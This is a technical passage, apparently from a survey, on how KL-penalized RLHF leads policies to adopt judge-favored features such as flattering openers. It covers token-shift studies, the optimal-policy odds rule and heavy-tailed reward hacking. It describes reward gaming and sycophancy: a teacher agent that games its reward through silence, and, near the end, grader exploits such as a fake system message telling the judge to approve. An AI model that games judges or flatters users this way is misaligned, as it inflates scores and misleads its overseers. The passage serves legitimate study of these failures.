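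Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would label very positive. One of their comparison methods was Ziegler and colleagues' KL-penalized training, with a target of 6 nats. Two texts made up about 80% of 10,000 samples from the resulting policy, and one of them began by thanking readers for supporting journalism. Filtering GPT-2's own output for positive text would have kept the variety of that text. Training on the reward without a KL penalty moved the policy much further from GPT-2.

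The team also tested whether ordinary supervised training could reproduce a filtered distribution. They drew a million samples from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on most of those. When the model best predicted held-out examples, only 56% of its samples contained the word. Further training raised the rate, but the model began to memorize its training examples, which moves it further from the original. The experiment used a very small model and few examples, so a current model would probably get closer to the minimum KL divergence. The word could also appear anywhere in the text, which makes it a harder target than an opener.

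Best-of-n sampling can be efficient when the judge rewards only one feature. Suppose a judge rewards only the 10% opener and ties are broken at random. The best of 22 responses then has the opener about 90% of the time, with a KL of 1.76 nats, the minimum for that frequency. Reinforcement learning usually needs more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement in score. Gao and colleagues found that the difference was large. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while even choosing the best of 60,000 responses amounted to only about 10 nats. They attribute this to best-of-n searching close to the reference model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the previous one ended.

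However, in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks with no KL penalty and found that reinforcement learning ended closer to the starting model in KL divergence than supervised fine-tuning did at similar accuracy. They argue that this happens because the policy learns from its own samples, which tend to be solutions that were already fairly likely.

Reinforcement learning still fell short of the best possible result in a small image-classification problem where the closest distribution that solved the task could be calculated. Training directly on that distribution preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The rewards in these experiments depended only on whether the model succeeded. A learned judge can reward many features at once, so a policy trained against one may end further from the minimum KL divergence for any single feature.

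## Which tokens fine-tuning changes and how early tokens steer the rest

A policy can open every answer with "Great question!" at close to the minimum KL only if training changes its predictions for the first few tokens and leaves its later predictions almost unchanged. Researchers can look for this pattern by giving the same text to the model before and after fine-tuning and comparing its next-token predictions at each position. Most of these comparisons start from a pretrained model that has never acted as an assistant, or involve training on problems with checkable answers, so they are indirect evidence about chat models trained against a judge.

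### Token ranks before and after fine-tuning

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuned chat models to answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing the most probable token. They then checked how the corresponding pretrained model ranked each token after the same preceding text. They called a token unshifted if the pretrained model also ranked it first, marginal if it came second or third, and shifted if it came lower.

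For Llama-2-7B, 77.7% of the fine-tuned model's tokens were also the pretrained model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. The shifted tokens, those outside the top three, were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the "Great" of "Great question". Fine-tuning mostly left factual tokens unchanged. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the pretrained model also ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first.

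In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the same method on models trained to solve reasoning problems. Their starting models were already instruction-tuned, so comparing the trained models with them is closer to what a KL penalty measures. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt against one another. The table gives the percentage of positions in each category.

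| Fine-tuned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, supervised training and RLHF | 77.7 | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| Reasoning model, supervised training | 78.9 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| Reasoning model, GRPO | 95.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Supervised training shifted words typical of its examples' style, such as "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm". GRPO shifted far fewer positions, and the affected words had more to do with computation, such as "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always act mainly on style. When the reward depends on a correct answer, a friendlier opening doesn't directly increase it. Training with a judge that rewards headers should shift different tokens, though neither team tested this.

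The Llama-2 result also can't isolate the effect of preference training. Lin and colleagues also examined two chat models that had received only supervised training, and these had similarly few shifted tokens, including many of the same words.

Classifying tokens by rank can also miss changes that matter for KL. In the running example, the reference model starts 12.5% of answers with "Great", which could easily be its second or third choice. If the policy always started with "Great", this method would count the token as marginal, although the change adds 2.08 nats. A token that was already the first choice can rise from 40% to 100%, adding 0.92 nats, and still count as unshifted.

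### Uncertain positions

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) found that shifted tokens tend to occur where the pretrained model gives no token a high probability. The paper compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version on grade-school math problems. Where the pretrained model's top token had a probability below 10%, the two models' top tokens differed more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of positions had a top token with a probability below 50% under the pretrained model, but those positions included over 80% of the shifted tokens.

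This pattern is unsurprising given the KL formula. If the reference model gives its most likely token a probability of 98%, all other tokens share the remaining 2%, so always writing a different token adds at least 3.9 nats of KL divergence. If the most likely token has only 40%, another token might have 20%, and always writing that one adds 1.6 nats. Probability is often spread out like this at the start of an answer, because many openings are reasonable.

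Fine-tuning tends to change tokens where the original model was uncertain, but it can also change confident predictions. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on math. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with stricter constraints. SimpleRL's changes fell mostly where the original model was uncertain, while DAPO also overrode confident predictions. The missing penalty may not be the reason, because in a smaller model trained with DAPO, relaxing the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability also led to more changes at confident positions.

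The team measured change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. On competition math problems, this divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. A version with supervised training changed at many more positions.

These percentages can't be converted into a KL figure. Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, at any position. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to 1, that position adds 13.8 nats of KL but less than 0.69 nats of Jensen–Shannon divergence. Tiny changes can also add up over a long response, since 0.001 nats of KL at each of 10,000 positions totals 10 nats.

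### Where in a response the models differ

In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the KL divergence between the chat and pretrained models fell over the course of a response. Near the end, the pretrained model often assigned almost 100% probability to the token that the chat model wrote. By then, the earlier text had determined most of the style and content.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat and pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful answers written by another model. They found that the KL divergence between the two versions dropped especially steeply after the first few tokens, and concluded that most of the divergence produced by safety training was in those tokens.

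But a chat model would almost never write those answers, so the sum of these per-token values isn't the KL of either chat model. The team's explanation may still apply to style. RLHF scores only what the policy writes, so once nearly every response starts the same way, training has little effect on what the policy would write after a different start.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring per-token KL in a judge-trained chat model. It compares a Llama-3 chat model trained with DPO to its supervised starting point, the usual reference model. Over 1,000 instructions, per-token KL was high at the start of a response and then fell considerably.

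They then tested how much of the reward came from the early tokens. The DPO model wrote the first part of each answer and the reference model wrote the rest, so the second part added no KL. They scored the answers with FsfairX, one of the reward models that favored bold text in matched pairs. For a given KL, these answers scored higher than answers generated by blending the two models at every token. Answers that used the DPO model only at positions where the two models differed strongly also scored higher than the blended answers.

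This is good evidence that early changes raise reward with little KL divergence, but the early part of an answer includes more than the opener. It also sets the plan and format, and often gives the first facts. The same team trained reward models on shortened responses. When they kept only the first 40% of each response in one dataset, overall accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, going from 75.9% to 76.4%. But accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, which a gain on reasoning offset in the overall figure. With another dataset, chat accuracy rose slightly. So how much of a judge's preference can be inferred from an opening depends on the data.

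Fine-tuning doesn't always concentrate its changes at the start of a response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering, and their KL divergence from the original model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but very low on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the user's intent before deciding how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

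For models that reason before they answer, the token that determines the answer's style may therefore come well before the answer begins. If the reasoning already includes a plan for a warm, heavily formatted answer, the reference model may also continue in that style, so the answer itself would add little KL.

### How a first word changes what follows

An unusual opening changes the reference model's predictions for the tokens that follow, so the rest of a response can look quite different even if every later per-token KL term is zero.

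Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested how the first token affects accuracy by fixing only that token and letting the model continue normally. On grade-school math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first token an average probability of 65%, and its 20th most likely about 1 in 77,000. It solved 87.7% of problems when forced to start with the most likely token and 85.4% when forced to start with the 20th.

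The continuations nevertheless differed in meaning. Kim and No removed the first token from each response and measured how varied the remaining text was. Responses that all began with the 20th choice were more varied than ordinary samples, and responses that began with a random choice from the top 20 were the most varied. The first token changed how the model reached its answer much more than it changed the chance of reaching it, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the difference.

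A few words can also change how well a model performs. Fei and colleagues had a large pretrained model write answers, with a smaller chat model supplying a word wherever the pretrained model was uncertain. The chat model wrote about 10% of the tokens. In one example, it contributed "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", after which the pretrained model worked through the problem step by step and got it right.

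On grade-school math, Llama-2-70B alone solved 10% of problems and the small chat model solved 25.5%. Together they solved 46.2%, close to the 48.5% of Llama-2-70B's chat version. But the inserted words came throughout the answer, and the small model also decided when to stop, so the gain can't be attributed to the opening alone. The Qwen Pilot Team found a similar effect with models trained on math. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers recovered the gains from training, and inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers erased them.

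Lin and colleagues observed that phrases such as "Here are some" often lead to a list. A policy may therefore be able to produce more lists by changing a couple of early words, with little or no additional KL from the list's own tokens. The mechanism doesn't depend on the particular words, so it could also apply to an opening compliment, but none of these experiments measured what follows one.

Such a side effect could be large. In the earlier emoji example, a policy that always used the opener and otherwise followed the reference model would raise the share of answers with emoji from 5% to 20%, and all of its KL divergence from that model would come from the opener.

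Kim and No also found that an opener can become more common even when the reward doesn't favor it. During reinforcement learning on math, the probability of the most common first token rose steadily, although the choice of first token had little to do with correctness. The algorithm gives every token in a successful response the same credit, and the most common opener appears in most of the successful responses. A universal opener is therefore weak evidence that the judge rewarded the opener itself. Raising a first token's probability from 65% to 100% adds only about 0.43 nats of KL divergence.

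### A theorem about simple behavior

Cohen and colleagues proved that a model can behave radically differently from an idealized reference model while staying within a limited KL budget. Their reference model imitates people its designers trust. It is a weighted mixture of every computer program that could predict those people's actions. Each program's initial weight halves with every extra bit of length, and programs that predict the actions well then gain weight. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, is a standard theoretical ideal of prediction, but no computer can run it exactly.

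Suppose something unprecedented happens. The theorem states that, for any reward target below the maximum, some policy has an expected reward above that target while its total KL from the reference model stays under a fixed limit. The expectation is based on the reference model's own predictions about the world. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward function, the unprecedented event, and the reward target multiplied by the probability of the history so far, plus a constant for a program that searches for a good policy.

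The proof pairs each program in the mixture with a twin that makes the same predictions until the unprecedented event and then follows the high-reward policy. If describing this switch takes D extra bits, the twin's initial weight is at least 2⁻ᴰ times the original's. Training data can't change their relative weights, because the event has never happened. When it does happen, the mixture therefore gives the high-reward policy at least about a 2⁻ᴰ share of its probability. Following that policy for the rest of the agent's life then produces a KL divergence from the mixture of at most D ln 2 (about 0.69D) nats.

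The limit doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life, and it applies even if the trusted people would never act that way. More training data helps very little. It can increase the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A policy can have low KL from a model that imitates people and still have high KL from the people themselves. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator takes it once in 1,000 cases. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator and infinite KL from the people.

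The theorem is little help in setting a practical KL limit. If the switch took 1,000 bits to describe, the guarantee would be 693 nats, far above the 6 or 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. The theorem also concerns policies with nearly maximal reward, whereas a flattering opener might increase reward only slightly. It does explain why continuing a strange pattern, once it has begun, can add little KL divergence when the predictor has to allow for simple possibilities.

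Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to total variation distance, which depends on differences in probability instead of ratios. Raising one response's probability from 5% to 15% and raising another's from one in ten billion to about 10% both give a total variation distance of 0.1. The KL is 0.07 nats for the first and 1.98 for the second. They would keep the KL penalty and replace the reference model with a more cautious imitator.

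### The silent teacher

Their experiment with a chat "teacher" tested part of this argument on a real language model. As described earlier, the teacher was rewarded for a student's positive replies and learned to stay silent. The teacher's reference model was Mixtral without instruction tuning.

The team first tried the usual constant penalty on KL. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty was too small to hold it back, and a larger penalty prevented it from learning at all. So they used a hard limit instead, raising it gradually to 10 or 20 nats during training.

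They trained three agents with the higher limit and four with the lower limit of 10 nats, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore come only from agents that had found a good way to use their budget, and don't show how often training would find one.

The agents with a 10-nat KL budget used almost all of it switching to silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the one from the less heavily optimized teacher.

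| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The extra 10 nats made the teacher worse and its behavior simpler. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old and easily misled judge, but the transcripts support its verdict. In one, the agent repeatedly said nothing to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you."

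Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that one step of their argument remains untested. Their theorem assumes that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. Silence is simple and probably earned close to the most reward available, but its simplicity doesn't depend on its reward, so the experiment doesn't test this assumption. The experiment does support the other steps, which are that a predictive model gives some probability to simple behavior people would rarely show, and that reinforcement learning can amplify it.

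### Total KL and KL per token

The agent's average KL was only about 0.04 nats per token with the 10-nat limit and 0.08 with the 20-nat limit. Longer episodes lowered these averages without making silence less common, because they just added time after the switch.

The standard KL penalty is a total over the whole response, as in Lambert's example code, which sums the log-probabilities. A given opener therefore adds the same amount to the penalty in a short answer as in a long one.

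A per-token limit would allow the longer of the two answers more total KL. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer is allowed 1 nat, enough to raise the opener from 10% to about 69% of answers. A 500-token answer is allowed 5 nats, enough to put the opener in every answer and leave more than half for other changes. If a penalty divides KL by response length, a policy can also reduce the penalty for its opener by writing longer answers.

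Total KL has the opposite weakness when a policy makes small changes throughout. Slight shifts in word choice at every position add up over a long answer, so a limit on total KL that suits short summaries may be too strict for essays. But total KL is the better guide for a habit that sustains itself once it starts.

### From silence to openers and headers

Once the first header has appeared, later ones should add less KL, as with silence. An opener is simpler still because it occurs only once per answer. In a long conversation, earlier compliments may also make the next one more likely, as earlier silences did for the teacher.

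Cohen and colleagues were concerned with behavior that trusted people would never show, in situations with no precedent. Compliments and headers don't require the theorem's unusual conditions. They are common in the text that chat models learn from, so a reference model can give them substantial probability even if its knowledge of people has no gaps.

The comparison depends on the reference model. Plain Mixtral hadn't learned a particular assistant style, while most RLHF runs start from an instruction-tuned model with a more fixed style. Kim and No found that on math problems, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B nearly always began with the same token, whereas the pretrained version spread its probability more widely. If a compliment were as rare as the 20th-choice token in their Qwen test, adding it to every response would take more than 11 nats, which exceeds the smaller of the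 teacher's two budgets. The 10% base rate in the running example may be realistic for casual questions but far too high for math.

The rewards also add up differently. The teacher received another 0.5 for each silent exchange, and shorter turns made room for more exchanges. A judge usually scores an answer once, so a compliment earns its bonus once, and a tenth header may add little to the bonus from the first. Silence therefore probably brought in much more reward than compliments or headers do.

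The largest difference is that the experiment used a hard limit on KL. KL below the limit carried no penalty, so the teacher gained nothing by staying further under it. An ordinary penalty subtracts β points from the score for each nat, starting with the first. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how much behavior can change within 10 or 20 nats, but it can't show whether a small bonus would be enough to produce that change under a penalty.

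## When a KL-penalized policy adopts a judge-favored feature

Under an ordinary KL penalty, even a small bonus can make a feature appear in nearly every response if β is small enough. The penalized objective has an exact solution, so the feature's rate in the best policy follows from its base rate p, its bonus b and β.

### The optimal policy

For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes expected score − β × KL is

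π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(score(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the reference model's average of exp(score/β), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is old in physics and control theory, and DPO is built on it. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the score and putting the result into the objective gives, for any policy π,

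expected score − β × KL(π ‖ ref) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The last KL term is zero if π is π\* and positive otherwise, so only π\* reaches the maximum. Dymetman also shows that π\* has a lower KL divergence from the reference model than any other policy with the same average score.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses under this policy. Z cancels, which leaves

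π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = ref(y₁)/ref(y₂) × exp([score(y₁) − score(y₂)]/β)

Small differences in score therefore become large differences in probability. With β = 0.1, if one response scores 0.23 points higher than another, its probability relative to the other is about ten times what it was under the reference model. Two responses with equal scores keep their original probability ratio, however small β is.

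### The odds rule

To find how often the optimal policy shows a feature, one adds up the reweighted probabilities of all responses that have it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, do this for any yes-or-no property of a response. Let m₁ be the reference model's average of exp(score/β) over responses with the feature, and m₀ the average over responses without it. The feature's rate q then satisfies

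q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀

If the feature adds b points and is independent of the rest of the score, m₁/m₀ is exp(b/β), so

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(b/β)

The penalized optimum multiplies the feature's odds by exp(b/β). In the running example, the opener's base rate is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose its bonus is 0.5 points. With β = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of e, and the opener appears in 23% of answers. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 148, and it appears in 94%. The rate passes one half when β falls below

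b / ln[(1 − p)/p] = 0.5 / ln 9 ≈ 0.23

The KL formula leads to the same rule. Raising q adds KL at a rate of ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[p/(1 − p)] nats per unit of q. This rate is zero at q = p, so the first small increase adds almost no KL, and any positive bonus b raises q at least a little. The policy stops raising q where β times this rate equals b.

The table gives the bonus, in points, that would bring a feature to half of all responses.

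| Base rate | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.46 | 2.30 |
| 0.01% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 4.61 |

With β = 0.05, the default that Lambert gives for open-instruct, a 10% feature needs a bonus of only 0.11 points. By the log-odds conversion, a judge with that bonus would prefer the version with the feature in 53% of matched pairs, a preference that a small test could easily miss. This comparison assumes that the developer doesn't rescale the scores before training.

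The rule applies to each prompt separately. If the base rate is 19% on half the prompts and 1% on the rest, a bonus of 0.5 with β = 0.1 raises those rates to 97% and 60%. The average is 79%, compared with 94% if every prompt had a base rate of 10%.

Training doesn't reach the exact optimum, but a policy whose objective value is close to the maximum must show the feature at a similar rate. Dymetman's identity implies that a policy 0.01 points short of the maximum at β = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from π\*. If the optimum shows the opener in 94% of answers, this policy must show it in at least 81%.

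The independence assumption matters more. Suppose answers with the opener score 0.5 points higher on average than answers without it, but their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.5. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the log of the opener's odds changes by 0.5/β − 0.08/β². As β falls, the opener's rate rises from 10% to a peak of about 20% at β = 0.32, returns to 10% at β = 0.16, and drops to 0.6% at β = 0.1. This happens because a weakly penalized policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, which in this example mostly lack the opener. Shapira and colleagues warn that the reverse can also happen, with a few very high-scoring responses making an undesirable property spread even if the judge penalizes it on average.

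### Covariance with the score

Shapira and colleagues also prove a result that needs no independence assumption. As the penalty loosens, so that 1/β increases, a feature's rate changes according to

change in rate per unit of 1/β = covariance of the feature with the score

where the covariance is over responses from the current optimal policy, not from the reference model. A feature spreads if responses that have it currently score above average, whatever the reason. An opener that the judge ignores would still become more common if it tended to come before better answers.

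For an independent feature with bonus b that appears in a fraction q of responses, the covariance is b × q(1 − q). As the penalty loosens, the feature's rate grows slowly while the feature is rare, fastest when it appears in half of responses, and slowly again as it nears all of them. If the reference model almost always or almost never shows the feature, loosening the penalty slightly barely changes its rate.

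Shapira and colleagues tested whether the judge's average preference predicts the direction of change. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts. When the team then applied best-of-n sampling to a different model, agreement rose with n on the prompts where the reward model had favored it and fell on the others.

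The prediction and the selection used the same reward model, so part of the agreement follows from the setup. Still, the experiment shows that a preference measured on one model's instructed responses carries over to another model's ordinary responses. It tests the direction of change but not its size.

The same analysis shows that subtracting β ln(m₁/m₀) points from every response that has a feature would keep the feature at exactly its base rate. For an independent feature, this penalty equals the bonus b. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest one to π\*, in KL divergence, that doesn't raise the feature above its base rate. They didn't train a model this way, and doing so would require a reliable detector for the feature.

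### A feature against quality

A judge also rewards real improvements in quality, so quality covaries with the score too. If the score is the sum of independent parts, then as 1/β increases, the average of each part grows at a rate equal to its variance under the current policy. Early gains therefore divide between the feature and quality in proportion to the variance each contributes to the score, regardless of their actual value.

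A feature with p = 0.1 and b = 1 contributes a variance of b² × p(1 − p), or 0.09, to the score. Suppose the judge measures quality without error, and quality is independent of the feature and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, so its variance is also 0.09. Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(score/β) raises its mean by variance/β, leaves its spread unchanged, and gives a KL divergence of variance/(2β²).

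| β | Rate of feature | Points gained from feature | Points gained from quality | KL from feature (nats) | KL from quality (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 45% | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 1/3 | 69% | 0.59 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 1/5 | 94% | 0.84 | 0.45 | 1.96 | 1.13 |
| 1/10 | 99.96% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 4.50 |
| 1/20 | 100% | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.30 | 18.00 |

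The feature and quality raise the score at the same rate at first, but the feature soon contributes more because the variance of its contribution rises from 0.09 to 0.25 as it spreads from 10% to 50% of responses. The variance of quality stays at 0.09. At β = 1/3, the feature has supplied more than two-thirds of the total gain in score.

The feature's variance falls back to 0.09 when its rate reaches 90%, at β ≈ 0.23. As β decreases further, quality adds points faster than the feature does. The feature can never add more than 0.90 points, because its rate can't exceed 100%. At β = 0.1 the two have added about the same amount, and almost all later gains come from quality. But loosening the penalty doesn't remove the feature, which by then is in nearly every response.

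If the standard deviation of quality is more than half the feature's bonus b, quality adds points faster than the feature at every β, because the variance of the feature's contribution is at most b²/4. With this quality distribution, the opener worth 0.5 points always adds less than quality. At β = 0.1, the opener has added 0.42 points and quality has added 0.90. The opener still appears in 94% of answers, because the odds rule contains no term for quality. A policy can therefore use a favored feature in most answers even when most of its improvement comes from better quality.

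The policy starts to adopt rarer features at lower values of β. With b = 1 and a base rate of 1%, the feature has gained only 0.16 points at β = 1/3, compared with 0.27 for quality. At β = 1/5, it has overtaken quality, 0.59 points to 0.45.

The quality column follows a known limit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). With σ = 0.3 and 4.5 nats, that is 0.9 points. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that a limit proportional to √K holds whenever high scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. Doubling the maximum gain in quality therefore takes four times the KL, whereas ln(1/p) nats is enough for every response to have a feature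 that the reference model produces with probability p.

Real judges also measure quality imperfectly, so the table overstates the gain in quality. In Aouad and colleagues' model, M comparisons can raise true quality by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2aM)), where a is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. With the 71,600 pairs in UltraFeedback and a = 0.001, KL beyond about 5 nats could not raise true quality any further. The model assumes that a comparison gives the judge no information about other responses, which is too pessimistic for a reward model that generalizes. But Gao and colleagues found that true quality can even fall at high KL.

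### Best-of-16

Best-of-n sampling has no β, but it also favors whatever makes scores vary. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling changes a feature's rate by n times the covariance between the feature and uⁿ⁻¹, where u is a response's rank, scaled to between 0 and 1.

Picking the best of 16 samples gives a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats from the reference model. If 10% of the reference model's responses have a feature, the chance that at least one of the 16 samples has it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, so a judge that scored only that feature would raise it to 81% of responses.

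Adding quality barely changes the result. If the feature is worth 1 point and quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest-scoring of 16 responses has the feature about 78% of the time. Its quality is on average 0.24 points above the reference model's, compared with 0.53 points if the judge had ignored the feature. More than half of the possible improvement is lost because, with a fixed number of samples, choosing responses for their opener means passing over better answers.

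By the judge's scores, the selected response would still beat a new sample from the reference model 94% of the time. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is the highest win rate possible with 16 samples, so the judge's win rate does not reveal the problem.

A KL-penalized policy with the same KL divergence of 1.84 nats would have β ≈ 0.29, show the feature in 78% of responses and gain 0.31 points of quality. Best-of-16 comes close to these results. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) explains part of the similarity by showing that a policy that meets the same KL limit and earns nearly the optimal score must be close to the optimal policy in KL divergence.

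### Rare responses with enormous scores

The optimal policy exists only if the reference model's average of exp(score/β) is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when that average is infinite.

A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For a judge with heavy-tailed scores, there is provably a policy with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. The proof picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of responses that score above it to c/t, which adds at least about c points to the average score. As t increases, the policy uses these responses so rarely that the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

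Suppose a response from the reference model has a 1/t² chance of scoring above t. One response in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that uses such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. One response in a trillion scores above a million, and using those once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. If the high scores are judge errors, the policy's quality does not improve.

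An opener is common and earns a small bonus, so the policy ends up using it in nearly every response. At the opposite extreme, with heavy tails, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model and gets its score from a few bizarre responses. The KL penalty prevents neither, but a reader would notice the opener immediately and might never see one of the bizarre responses.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero if quality has no upper bound, the judge's errors are independent of quality, and neither the errors nor quality has a heavy tail. The worked example meets these conditions, and its quality keeps rising. But the feature also comes to appear in every response, so the result doesn't rule out stylistic habits.

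The guarantee requires the judge's errors to be independent of quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution and the judge's errors average zero at every level of quality, but the errors are large for middling responses and absent for very good or very bad ones. Selecting for higher and higher scores then picks middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, and average quality returns to where it started.

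The team tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they also searched for token sequences that would maximize Starling's score.

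The best sequence scored 2.24, while Llama's ordinary output averaged 0.33. Its log probability under Llama was about −1,340, so using it in just 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL and only about 0.02 points of score. If the scores had been heavy-tailed, a policy could have gained a lot of score for little KL. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and both reward models are old and small, so a larger judge or a stronger search could produce a different result. A judge that grades on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, can't have heavy-tailed scores, though it can still favor openers.

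*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL keeps the gain in score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed judges. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case, and it gives more weight to large probability ratios. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a Rényi divergence of 4.6 nats at order 2, compared with a KL of 0.08 nats.

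A Rényi divergence penalty offers no more protection than a KL penalty against a common feature. Suppose the reference model uses an opener in 10% of responses, and the policy uses it in all of them but is otherwise unchanged. Every response with that opener becomes 10 times as likely. Because this ratio is the same for all of them, the Rényi divergence is 2.30 nats at every order, equal to the KL divergence.

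## Which judge-favored features training finds first

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce features that appear in the policy's outputs during training. A feature's base rate therefore determines how often training can reward it, as well as how much KL divergence results from including it in every response. Without a KL penalty, this divergence doesn't matter, but a rare feature still has to appear before training can reward it.

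A feature's rarity affects how often it appears in training samples far more than it affects the KL divergence needed to make it appear in every response. Suppose each training step uses 256 responses. A feature with a base rate of 10% appears in about 26 of them, while one with a base rate of 0.01% appears about once every 39 steps. The rarer feature appears a thousand times less often, but making it universal takes only four times as much KL divergence.

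A small bonus is also hard to detect among other differences in score. Suppose a feature adds 0.1 points and everything else about a response varies the score with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the feature appears in 10% of responses, the bonus can be estimated from a single step with a standard error of about 0.06 points. If it appears in 0.01% of responses, it occurs only about eight times in 300 steps, and the standard error after all 300 is 0.11 points, which is larger than the bonus.

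### Predicting the first exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether the base rate and the judge's preference together predict which flaw a policy exploits first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. A language-model judge compared each answer with a reference solution and accepted or rejected the answer. This verdict was the only reward.

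They studied 14 patterns that some judges accept in place of an answer. One is the opener "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Others include a lone "{", a bare claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system message telling the grader to approve. For each judge, they measured a pattern's false-positive rate, the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted it as correct. A pattern's exposure is then

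exposure = 256 × base rate × false-positive rate

which is the number of rewarded responses with that pattern that the starting policy would produce per training step.

The original model almost never wrote these patterns, so the team raised their base rates by replacing some of the model's own correct answers with the patterns and fine-tuning it on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at each level. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers using it had risen by at least five percentage points on two consecutive tests.

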